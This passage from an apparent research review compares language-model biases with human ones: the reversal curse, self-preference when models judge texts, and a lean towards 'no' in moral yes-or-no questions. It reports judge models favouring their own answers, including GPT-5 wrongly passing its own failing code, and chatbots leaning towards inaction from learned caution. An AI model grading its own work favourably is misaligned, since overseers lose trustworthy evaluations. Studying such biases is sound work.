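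The models also had to learn how to use such a memory. Some training documents contained a fact and its reversal together, which gave the models practice at reversing a fact in the prompt. Without those documents, accuracy on the 200 fell to about 12 per cent, even though the right fact was still in the prompt.

These results partly support the objection. They suggest that the models lack a kind of memory, and that a model with that memory behaves much more like a person. But Lampinen and colleagues chose the documents themselves, and finding the right one is part of the problem. A person who hears "*Abyssal Melodies*" has to recall a sentence that began with somebody's name, which is already a step from B to A. People can recall an event from almost any part of it, and a search engine can find a document by any word in it. A language model apparently cannot retrieve information from its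 weights this way, at least after ordinary training.

Rehearsal may also give people an advantage. Someone who wants to remember a new fact often repeats it in their own words, and may well reverse it ("the *Abyssal Melodies* man, that's Hawthorne"). Gemini did something similar when it trained on its own inferences. GPT-3 was trained on 30 wordings of each fact, but none of them reversed it. If people reverse facts only because they rehearse them, human memory may be about as one-directional as a model's, and the difference lies in what people do with a fact after they hear it.

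That seems unlikely to explain everything. The people in Navarro and Wasserman's experiments formed backward links even though these cost them money, and four-month-old infants presumably do not repeat facts to themselves in other words. But those experiments used pictures and sounds rather than sentences, and none of them tested people weeks later, when they might still have known a fact but no longer remembered learning it. Knowing a fact in this way would be the closest human equivalent of a fact in a model's weights. Everyday knowledge can't replace such a test, because people have usually met a fact like "Paris is the capital of France" in both directions.

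How much the reversal curse counts against shared cognition therefore depends on which system is compared with a person. The difference is large for a network that answers from its weights alone, and neither bigger versions of GPT-3 nor more training sentences reduced it. Most of the difference in behaviour should disappear for a chatbot that can search for documents and read them before it answers. The curse is not good evidence in either case that models reason differently from people, because a model with "A is B" in its context can infer that B is A as well as a person can.

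## Rating one's own text too highly

Several studies suggest that language models show self-preference, which means that as judges they favour their own output over equally good output by others. Unlike the reversal curse, this bias has an obvious counterpart in people, who often overrate their own work. But a person may overrate an essay out of pride, or because they remember writing it, and it is unclear whether a model has anything like either. Self-preference is also hard to measure, and much of what early studies measured was probably something else.

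### How a model judges two texts

Developers comparing two models often use a language model as the judge, because people would take too long to read thousands of answers. The judge gets the question, both answers and an instruction to reply with "1" or "2" for the better one. The developers scale the probabilities of those two tokens to add up to 100 per cent and use them as the answers' scores. They then swap the answers, ask again and average the results, because judges have a strong position bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), swapping two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference 25 per cent of the time and Llama 2's 89 per cent of the time.

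The simplest measure of self-preference is the share of the vote that a judge gives to its own text. Suppose two models judge the same pairs of summaries, where each model wrote one summary in every pair. The first gives itself 70 per cent of the vote and the second gives itself 55. The shares add up to 125 per cent, so the models can't both be right. Panickssery and colleagues found totals above 100 per cent for every pair of models they tested. However, a total above 100 per cent does not show which model is biased, or by how much.

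Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used people's votes as the standard. They took real conversations in which users had chosen between two models' answers, and calculated

bias = P(judge picks its own | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other | people prefer the other)

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred the other answer. The difference between these rates gives it a bias score of 0.52, the highest of eight models. Three of the others had negative scores, meaning that they underrated their own answers.

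This measure probably exaggerates GPT-4's bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these pairs and the other answer in 278. When one model is that much better, many of the votes against it will be close calls or odd choices, and a competent, unbiased judge would also prefer GPT-4's answer in some of those cases.

### Whether models recognise their own writing

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each article also had a summary written by a person. The researchers then showed each model two summaries of the same article, one of them its own, and asked either which was better or which it had written.

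All three models showed some self-recognition, the ability to tell their own output from text by others. GPT-4 was right 73.5 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from people's but not from those of the other models. The models did worse when they were shown only one summary at a time, and GPT-4 very rarely said it had written a summary, even when it had.

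The team then used 500 articles to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. On the other 500, both models were now right more than 90 per cent of the time. They also preferred their own summaries more strongly than before. Across the different versions of the models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition, even when the training and test articles came from different collections.

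This is better evidence of causation than a correlation across existing models, because the researchers changed self-recognition and self-preference changed with it. They also ruled out some other explanations. Judges did not favour the fine-tuned models' summaries over the original models', so better writing does not explain the stronger self-preference. To check whether any fine-tuning would have had the same effect, the team trained other versions on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. In these versions, self-preference still had the same linear relationship to self-recognition.

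Panickssery and colleagues present this as evidence, not proof, that recognition causes preference. One reason for caution is that the two questions had almost the same format. Both came with an article and two summaries, and both required the answer "1" or "2". A model trained on hundreds of examples to give the number of its own summary may keep doing so when asked which summary is better. In that case, its preference would come from a habit of answering learned in training, not from recognition.

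Later models have done badly when asked directly whether they wrote something. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to pick a text's author from a list of all ten. The models were right about 10 or 11 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent expected from guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7 per cent of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, apparently because they associate good writing with OpenAI and Anthropic. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out as the author, saying that GPT-5 had not been released yet.

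Models can still process their own text differently without being able to report that it is theirs. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chatbot models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts, and measured the entropy of each model's predictions. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. Every model had its lowest entropy while reading its own answers. Among models of different sizes, the effect was absent in the smallest and strongest in the largest. It was also absent in a large model that had only been pretrained.

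G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, and find that it uses a different mechanism from the one that lets a model report whether someone else inserted text into its response. Part of the effect comes from an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was, so it is hard to tell whether a model is recognising its own text or the text is just unsurprising to it.

### Text that the judge finds probable

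Wataoka and colleagues propose that model judges rate text more highly when they assign it high probability, whoever wrote it. A model usually assigns high probability to its own text, because it generated that text by picking probable tokens. If they are right, self-preference is closely related to the tendency to produce likely strings in the cipher experiments.

The usual measure of how surprising a text is to a model is its perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

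perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(token_i | earlier tokens))

If the model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. A lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model.

Wataoka and colleagues had six open models judge pairs of answers, grouped the pairs by the difference in the answers' perplexity, and compared the models' choices with people's. Most of the models favoured the less surprising answer, meaning the one with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people. Among pairs with the same difference in perplexity, whether the judge had written one of the answers had little effect for four of the six models.

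This explanation is simpler than recognition, but incomplete. The researchers could not get perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, so they never tested the explanation on it. A judge's preferences also depend on other things. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compares answers in different languages, reports correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preference.

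### When the judge is right to prefer itself

A judge that votes for its own answer may be correct. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with maths problems, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, all of which have answers a computer can check. Each of eleven models compared its own answers with those of seven other models.

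The better a model was at a task, the more often it preferred its own answers, and it was usually right to. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was the correct one 96.6 per cent of the time. On the other two tasks, the figures for the largest Qwen and Llama models were between 81 and 89 per cent.

Strong models did worse in the rarer cases where their own answer was wrong and the other answer was right. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 86 per cent of the time in maths and 73 per cent on MMLU. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference, and found that it tended to increase with a model's ability.

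But a model that chooses its own wrong answer may not be showing favouritism either. The problem is probably too hard for it, so it may be unable to tell which of two answers is right. It might have chosen the same wrong answer if another model had written it.

### Comparing one wrong answer with another

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested exactly that. They took questions that the judge had got wrong and recorded its vote for its own wrong answer against a correct one. Then they replaced its answer with a wrong answer by another model and recorded the vote again. The difference is the extra support that a wrong answer gets from being the judge's own:

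excess = vote(own wrong answer) − vote(another model's wrong answer)

Here is an invented example with three questions:

| Question | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| 2 | 40% | 45% | −5 points |
| 3 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Average | 55% | 50% | 5 points |

This judge gives 55 per cent of its vote to its own wrong answers and 50 per cent to wrong answers by others, so it can hardly tell right from wrong on these questions. The older method would use only the first figure, which looks like a serious bias, but only 5 of those 55 points, or about 9 per cent, depend on who wrote the answer. A statistical test then shows whether an average excess of that size could easily be due to chance.

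Roytburg and colleagues applied this method to the set-ups of four earlier studies, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference disappeared, and about half of the findings were no longer statistically significant. In 44 per cent of the experiments there was no excess at all, or a negative one. (For tasks without a checkable answer, such as summaries, other language models decided which text was worse.) These are some of the results:

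| Judge | Task | Vote for own worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Maths | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The last row comes from one of the collections that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-4 gave less support to its own inferior summaries than to other models' inferior ones, so the most famous example of self-preference may not be self-preference.

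Roytburg and colleagues attribute the part that disappeared to uncertainty. As evidence, they found that a judge's votes on a hard question were about equally uncertain whether or not the wrong answer was its own. The figure of 89.6 per cent mainly shows how much the older method exaggerated self-preference. A judge that guessed at random would give half its vote to its own wrong answers, and the older method would count all of that as self-preference. The bias that remains can still be large. An excess of 19 or 23 points is enough to decide many close comparisons, and on MMLU the excess grew steadily with model size across the five Qwen models.

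The remaining excess could arise without favoritism if a judge repeats its own mistake. If a model calculates 7 × 8 as 54, it will mark 54 as correct whoever gives that answer, but mark another model's 55 as wrong. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only other models' answers that contained the same wrong result. The findings were similar, though less precise.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

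The models in Roytburg's experiments are mostly from 2024 or earlier. Studies of newer judges disagree on how common self-preference is:

- *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that 8 of 20 models favoured their own output and 9 disfavoured it, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other 3 were close to zero.
- *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety with several leading models as judges, found no strong sign that judges were easier on models from their own company.
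- *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares each judge both with human ratings and with six other judges, and found self-preference in most cases.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had language models judge responses by simple pass-or-fail criteria, which should leave less room for taste. On programming tests that the code had failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code at 20 times the rate for code by unrelated models. Such errors were rare, and 97 per cent of GPT-5's verdicts were right. When the criteria were instructions such as using no commas, most judges favoured their own responses, but only two did so clearly.

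Having a model reason before it gives a verdict does not reliably reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg's results were inconsistent, and Pombal and colleagues saw no benefit from more reasoning on the test that uses instructions like the one about commas.

The clearest case of self-preference in recent models comes from medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to a question without knowing who had written them. For every answer, the researchers calculated

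rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

Every judge ranks the same answers, so a model that writes well does not count as biased just for ranking its own answer highly. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The smallest bias was 0.32 places, for Qwen 3.8 27B, and the largest was 2.94, for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4 per cent of its competitors, but most of this was deserved, because the other judges also ranked its answers highly. Qwen 3.8 27B usually ranked its own answer near the bottom, and the other judges ranked it even lower.

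(The average is slightly too high. When a judge moves its own answer up, it pushes the others down, so each model looks a little worse in its rivals' rankings than it should. If all the judges were equally biased, the true shift would be about 1.07 places.)

Rank bias can't show which judge is right, and doctors have not finished checking the answers. A model may rank its own answer highly because it contains the medical advice the model tends to give. This would be unsurprising, since the same weights produced both the advice and the ranking.

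Removing style as well as names seems to reduce self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models' tastes were distinctive enough that a simple program could identify which model had made a given selection about half the time. But when the models judged the selections without labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections, the strictness of the judges, and two judges that gave almost everything the same score.

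Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because a model's own selection should look the most familiar to it. That inference is debatable, because no model had written any of the text. Every selection consisted of sentences from the same list, in random order. The result fits Wataoka's explanation fairly well if familiarity depends on the wording.

In a second experiment, the researchers told each judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. Whether the label was true made no clear difference. In Ansari and colleagues' study, by contrast, showing the models' real names reduced self-preference by about 8 per cent. The two results are compatible if a model responds to the words "your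 own" but does not always connect its own name with itself, as when GPT-5 treated GPT-5 as a model that did not exist yet.

### How people rate themselves and their work

People show several biases of this kind. In 1979 Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples how much each partner contributed to household activities. The two partners' shares usually added up to more than the whole, the same sign of bias that Panickssery and colleagues found in pairs of models. Most drivers also consider themselves better than average, an example of the better-than-average effect. People also value things more when they have made them. In experiments that Michael Norton and colleagues published in 2012, people offered several times as much for their own clumsy origami as others did.

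People also tend not to notice such biases in themselves. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross) describes how people consider others more prone to bias than themselves.

In all these cases people know that they are judging themselves or their own work. A judge model usually lacks that information, so people who rate something of their own without recognising it are a better comparison. In *I like my voice better* (2013), the psychologists Susan Hughes and Marissa Harrison had 80 people rate the attractiveness of recorded voices, without telling them that their own voices were included. People rated their own voices as more attractive than others did. Ansari and colleagues made the same comparison with medical answers and got the same result.

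Some of the 80 participants may have recognised their own voices, although Newswise's *Hate the Sound of Your Voice?*, a press release about the study, says they rated them unknowingly. Recognition might even have lowered their ratings, since people often dislike recordings of themselves, as Hughes remarks in Nemo's *Why the Sound of Your Voice Makes You Cringe* (2021). *One's own and similar voices are more attractive than other voices* (2019) extends the finding to voices that resemble the listener's, which suggests that familiarity plays a part.

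Faces can be used to test the effect of familiarity, because people mostly see their own face in a mirror while their friends see it the right way round. In 1977 Theodore Mita and colleagues showed women a normal and a mirror-reversed photograph of themselves. The women tended to prefer the reversed one, while their friends tended to prefer the normal one. Vanity can't explain the difference, because both photographs showed the same face.

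The closest human parallel to a model judging its own text is a 2016 study by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues. People solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments, then evaluated what they believed were other people's arguments. One of these was their own, and more than half of those who did not notice rejected it. But to disguise the argument, the researchers had to tell people that they themselves had given a different answer. That gave people a reason to disagree with the argument, so the rejections may not show the opposite of self-preference.

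### Motive, memory and familiarity

People can come to overrate their own work in at least three ways, and models are not equally likely to share them.

A person may have a motive to protect their self-esteem. Sicoly and Ross (1977), in *Facilitation of ego-biased attributions by means of self-serving observer feedback*, told 70 women that they had succeeded or failed at a test of social sensitivity, then asked how responsible they were for the result. The women's answers showed biases that are hard to explain without such a motive. The best evidence for something similar in models is the effect of labelling text "your own". But a model could have learned from human writing that people speak well of their own work, and copied them, as models copied a preference for Tenits over Tanas. And when Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label raised scores for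 novelty but lowered them for feasibility.

Memory can cause this bias without vanity. Ross and Sicoly argued that people overestimate their share of joint work partly because they remember their own contributions more easily. As evidence, the couples they studied also claimed too much responsibility for bad things, such as starting arguments. In a typical experiment, a judge model has no memory of writing the text, because it sees the text in a new conversation. But a model does have a record of its writing when it reviews an answer it gave earlier in the same conversation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can check whether they intended to write a text by comparing it with their own earlier internal activity, and suggests that self-recognition might work this way.

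Familiarity is the cause of self-preference that models most plausibly share with people. It requires neither pride nor a memory of writing the text. It would explain why the bias persists when the judge doesn't know the author, and why it seemed to disappear when all the models used the same ready-made sentences. The evidence is far from complete, especially for the large commercial models whose perplexities researchers can't measure. A simpler possibility is that a judge agrees with what it wrote, as a person probably would with an old exam answer they didn't recognise as their own.

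So self-preference has a human counterpart. People overrate their own work when they know it is theirs, and apparently overrate their own voices even when they don't recognize them. Models might still be peculiar in preferring their own writing when nothing identifies the author. Trouche's study gives some reason to doubt that people have this preference, but it tested arguments that people had reason to reject, and did not test style.

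## Answering "no" to moral questions however they are put

Researchers usually test a model's moral views by asking it yes-or-no questions or having it choose between labelled options. Its answers can depend on an option's letter, an option's place in the list or a misspelling. A "no" to a moral question may therefore reflect a moral view, a bias toward the word "no", or both.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave moral dilemmas to people and to four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models showed the human preference for inaction more strongly than people did. In the same experiments, most of the models also leaned towards "no" however the question was phrased. People did not, so this second bias is apparently non-human.

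### Inaction and the word "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction. Parents show it if they refuse a vaccine because it might hurt their child, even though the disease is more dangerous.

The first study compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Thirteen set the greater good against a moral rule, as in a case about assisted suicide, and the models usually favoured doing nothing. The other nine set the greater good against self-interest, and the models were more altruistic than people. But according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models chose the altruistic option 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant doing nothing, and only about half the time when it meant acting. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

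A single yes-or-no question can't separate omission bias from a lean towards "no", because "no" usually means doing nothing. Rewording the question can. Suppose you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem:

| Question | "Yes" means | "No" means |
|---|---|---|
| Do you leave the call to help? | Acting | Doing nothing |
| Do you stay on the call rather than help? | Doing nothing | Acting |

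Someone with a strong omission bias answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. Answering "no" to both means recommending both staying and leaving, which a preference for inaction cannot explain.

Cheung and colleagues found this second pattern in most of the models in a study with 474 people. (A preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception.) They found it again in a study with 491 people, which used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

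The last study compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the two biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version had both. The version with only pretraining had neither, and neither did Centaur, a version further trained on data from psychology experiments. This evidence comes from one family of models, but it suggests that even the humanlike bias did not come from imitating human text. The chatbot may instead have learned to be cautious because its developers or the people who rated its answers preferred caution.

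A larger test of omission bias does not separate it from the bias toward answering "no". In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. One version of the question is whether to tell the friend to do it, and the other is whether to stop the friend, who is about to do it. Answering "no" means not intervening in both versions, so either bias could produce that answer, although the deer lives on in pain in the first version and dies quickly in the second.

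The share of dilemmas with two "no" answers ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. It was lower in the larger model of each family, falling in Llama 3.1, for example, from 49 per cent with 8 billion weights to 11 per cent with 70 billion. But "no" always meant inaction in this test, so the score can't distinguish a bias toward the word from a bias against acting. The rates are also higher than they would be for dilemmas in general, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The average was 30 per cent for these dilemmas and 17 per cent for random samples from the full set.

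### People's tendency to agree

In yes-or-no questions, people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which is called acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of about 10 per cent for the effect. Braun looked for the same bias in five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, using questions about legal texts. The models had to say, for example, whether a contract clause was valid or void, or whether they agreed, or disagreed, that it was valid.

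Braun concludes that the models lean towards "no" in English, whether "no" signals agreement or disagreement, but found no clear pattern in German or Polish. The published counts support only part of the conclusion about English. When a question offered two options, GPT-4o chose the first, such as "valid", 63 per cent of the time, but it agreed with that option only 42 per cent of the time when asked if it agreed. The other four models also agreed less often than their choices between the two options implied.

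The problem is that, for the question about disagreeing, Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model had chosen "void", even though a "no" there means that the clause is valid. A simpler check is to add the share of "yes" answers to "Do you agree?" to the share for "Do you disagree?". A consistent model should say "yes" to only one of the two questions, so the shares should add up to 100 per cent. They add up to 98 per cent for GPT-4o and to between 120 and 130 per cent for the other four models, which therefore lean towards "yes".

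These models rejected a suggested answer more often than they had when choosing between two answers. This is unlike acquiescence, but the models did not favour the word "no" in general. Some of this difference may also come from a preference for the first option in the original question.

### Labels that look like moral preferences

Labels can cause similar confusion. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto gave such cases to language models and reported their preferences, such as saving people over pets. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the test with 50,000 cases on Llama 2 7B chat, a small model from 2023.

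They then changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model now almost always chose (B) or failed to give a valid answer, and its apparent moral preferences almost entirely reversed.

The original set of cases did not spread the kinds of people at risk evenly over the two labels, so a model that always picks (B) can appear to have moral preferences. If option (B) spares the older group in 60 per cent of cases, for example, the model will seem to favour older people. When Oh and Demberg balanced the cases, several preferences disappeared in some models.

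They take the instability as evidence that the model lacks moral reasoning in such cases. That may be true of Llama 2 7B, but a strong preference for a label can also hide a moral view the model has. Researchers have to measure the preference and the view separately to tell which is the case.

### Verdict, word and place

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, did this in the summer of 2026 with 20 moral dilemmas and ten models. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. Most of them ran with several amounts of reasoning, which made 23 set-ups and 1.35 million trials. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other keeps to the rule. (The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer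 two about a vet.)

Suppose a model is asked "Do you approve?" about a course of action and then told to answer yes or no. It might answer "no" because it disapproves of the action, because it tends to say "no", or because it tends to choose the last option.

Replacing "approve" with "oppose" separates the moral view from the rest, because "no" now supports the course of action. Let p₁ be the probability that the model supports it when "yes" means support, and p₂ the probability that it supports it when "no" means support. Then

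stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

format effect = p₁ − p₂

The stance and the format effect both run from −1 to 1. Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" 20 per cent of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 90 per cent of the time. Then p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.9, so its stance is 0.2 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.1, which is slightly in favour of the action, although its answers to the first question alone would suggest that it is firmly against it. The format effect is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, a strong lean towards "no". The formulas separate the two because a moral view moves p₁ and p₂ in the same direction, while a lean towards "no" lowers p₁ and raises p₂.

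The format effect still combines the effect of the word with the effect of its position, so Huang also swapped the printed order to "no or yes". For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the format effect was −0.91 when "yes" came first, and the published figures imply about −0.48 when "no" came first. Half the sum of the two, −0.70, is the part due to the word, and half the difference, −0.21, is the part due to position. The model tended to choose "no" and, less strongly, whichever option came last.

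Even then, the word "yes" always goes with an affirmative verdict, whether the model affirms that it approves or that it opposes. To separate the word from the verdict, Huang had models answer with letters, where A might stand for "yes" in one prompt and "no" in another. Each combination of verb, letter and order appeared equally often, so if a model still gives the affirmative verdict more often than the negative one, neither the letter nor the order can be the cause. Huang calls this remaining preference verdict attachment.

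### What the separated effects look like

These are the results for some of the set-ups. A negative number means a lean towards "no", the option printed last, or the negative verdict.

| Model | Format effect, "yes" first | Due to the word | Due to the place | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
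| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5, no reasoning | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, most reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high reasoning | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.08 | +0.22 |

The largest format effects come almost entirely from the word and its position. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning are less certain than the others because more than half of its sets of answers were incomplete. GPT-5.6 Luna would pass a test that only swapped "approve" for "oppose", because its format effect is too small to distinguish from chance. But it has the largest bias toward the affirmative verdict of all the set-ups, and this bias persisted when Huang replaced the letters with numbers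 or with plus and minus signs.

A flipped question could miss such an attachment if the model were also biased against the word "yes", because the two effects would cancel out. This probably did not happen in Luna. When the labels were "I do" and "I do not", Luna leaned towards "I do", which would add to the attachment instead of cancelling it.

The attachment may come more from the verbs "approve" and "oppose". Huang retested three models with questions more like those of Cheung and colleagues, where each question asks about a different course of action, as in the roommate example. Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.13, no longer clearly different from zero, and Luna now leaned towards the word "no" (−0.29). Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 now answered "no" to almost everything. So all three models leaned towards "no" on the type of question that revealed the original bias, including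 Luna, which had seemed free of it.

Reasoning weakens the largest effects, as it does with lettered options, but a simple test can miss the change. As Luna's reasoning increased from none to low to high, its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 to 0.22, while its format effect stayed at about −0.08.

### The view behind the answer

A model that says "no" to everything might have no moral view at all. To check, Huang also had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was. Huang used 24 versions of this question, varying the scale, the wording, which end of the scale meant "acceptable", and which of the two courses the question was about. Huang calculated a model's stance, meaning its view once the effects of format cancel out, as the average rating of the rule-breaking course minus that of the other, again on a scale from −1 to 1.

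The models' stances were nearly stable across versions of a dilemma. For a typical dilemma, they varied by 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the model, while each model's stances on different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35. Even Sonnet 4.5, which leaned extremely towards "no", had a stance of +0.52 on a dilemma about assisted suicide, and this varied by only about 0.06.

The models' open-ended answers agreed with the ratings. Huang asked the models what they would do, without offering any options, and had two other models classify the replies. Both classifying models found a clear decision in 97.5 per cent of replies. Across the dilemmas, these decisions correlated with the ratings at about 0.87 in the median set-up.

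This also helps answer the objection that someone with no opinion can honestly say "no" to both the "approve" and "oppose" questions. The models seldom lacked an opinion when they could put it in their own words.

The format mattered most when a model was nearly undecided. Huang describes this with the formula

p = σ((stance ± m) ÷ s)

Here σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability, m is how far the format pushes the model, and s is how gradually the model's answers change as its stance changes. Suppose the format pushes the model 0.2 towards "no" and s is also 0.2. If the model's stance is 0, p₁ is 0.27 and p₂ is 0.73, a format effect of −0.46. If its stance is 0.8, p₁ is 0.95 and p₂ is 0.99, so the effect is only −0.04 although the push is the same.

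A small format effect can mean that format hardly affects a model, or that the model leaned too strongly towards one answer for an effect to show. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no effect from word or place, which is fairly good evidence that neither affects it much. Gemini 3 Flash also showed little effect, but it was close to undecided on only three, so the test is weak evidence about how format affects it.

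### Later models and everyday choices

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models, including some released after Huang's experiments, on 20 personal decisions rather than moral dilemmas. For example, Parikh might tell a model that someone is choosing between coffee and tea and ask whether coffee is the better choice, and in a separate conversation ask whether tea is. In another wording, the question was whether the person should go with coffee. A model that always picked one of the two options would answer "yes" half the time.

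| Model | "Yes" to "Is it the better choice?" | "Yes" to "Should I go with it?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39% | 84% |

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.8 never said that either option was better. The newest models in the table still say "no" more than half the time, but this is not necessarily a bias. Someone who likes coffee and tea equally can truthfully say that neither is better, and that either would be fine. A "no" may also be a refusal to choose for the user. A person read a sample of the longer replies and found that about half of those that began with "no" were refusals or some form of "it depends".

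The newest models therefore don't seem to have a fixed preference for the word "no", at least on harmless questions. Parikh's results can't show whether they still prefer it in moral dilemmas.

### How far people lack the bias

The evidence that people lack this bias is better than for most of the other biases, because Cheung and colleagues gave people and models the same dilemmas in the same wordings. People were slightly inconsistent, but even the most consistent of the four models had a gap between "yes" and "no" about twice as large as theirs. People also usually lean the other way, towards agreeing. Luna's tendency towards the affirmative verdict looks more like that human habit, although Huang tested no people.

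A lean towards "no" is weak evidence that models judge moral questions differently from people. In Huang's experiments, it distorted the yes-or-no answers of models whose ratings and free replies expressed much the same view each time, so it probably arises mostly when a model has to reduce its view to one word. Comparing models' moral views with people's by asking a single yes-or-no question therefore partly measures how much each tend to answer "no" regardless of their views.

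## What a fair comparison between people and models requires

Several biases from earlier sections shrink when the test changes. Models lose most of their preference for certain letters when they reason in writing, and models that can't reverse a fact stored in their weights can reverse it when it is in the prompt. A strange error may mean that a model lacks an ability people have, or only that the test made the ability hard to show. Psychologists who study babies and animals have dealt with this problem for decades. Researchers who study language models have debated it mostly in work on grammar, where two claims that people outperform models looked much weaker once other researchers changed the test.

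### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it. He thought linguistic theory should describe an ideal speaker without memory limits or distractions. Real speakers sometimes say "the keys to the cabinet is missing", although they know that "keys" needs a plural verb. Most people also stumble over "The cheese the mouse the cat chased ate was old", although it is grammatical.

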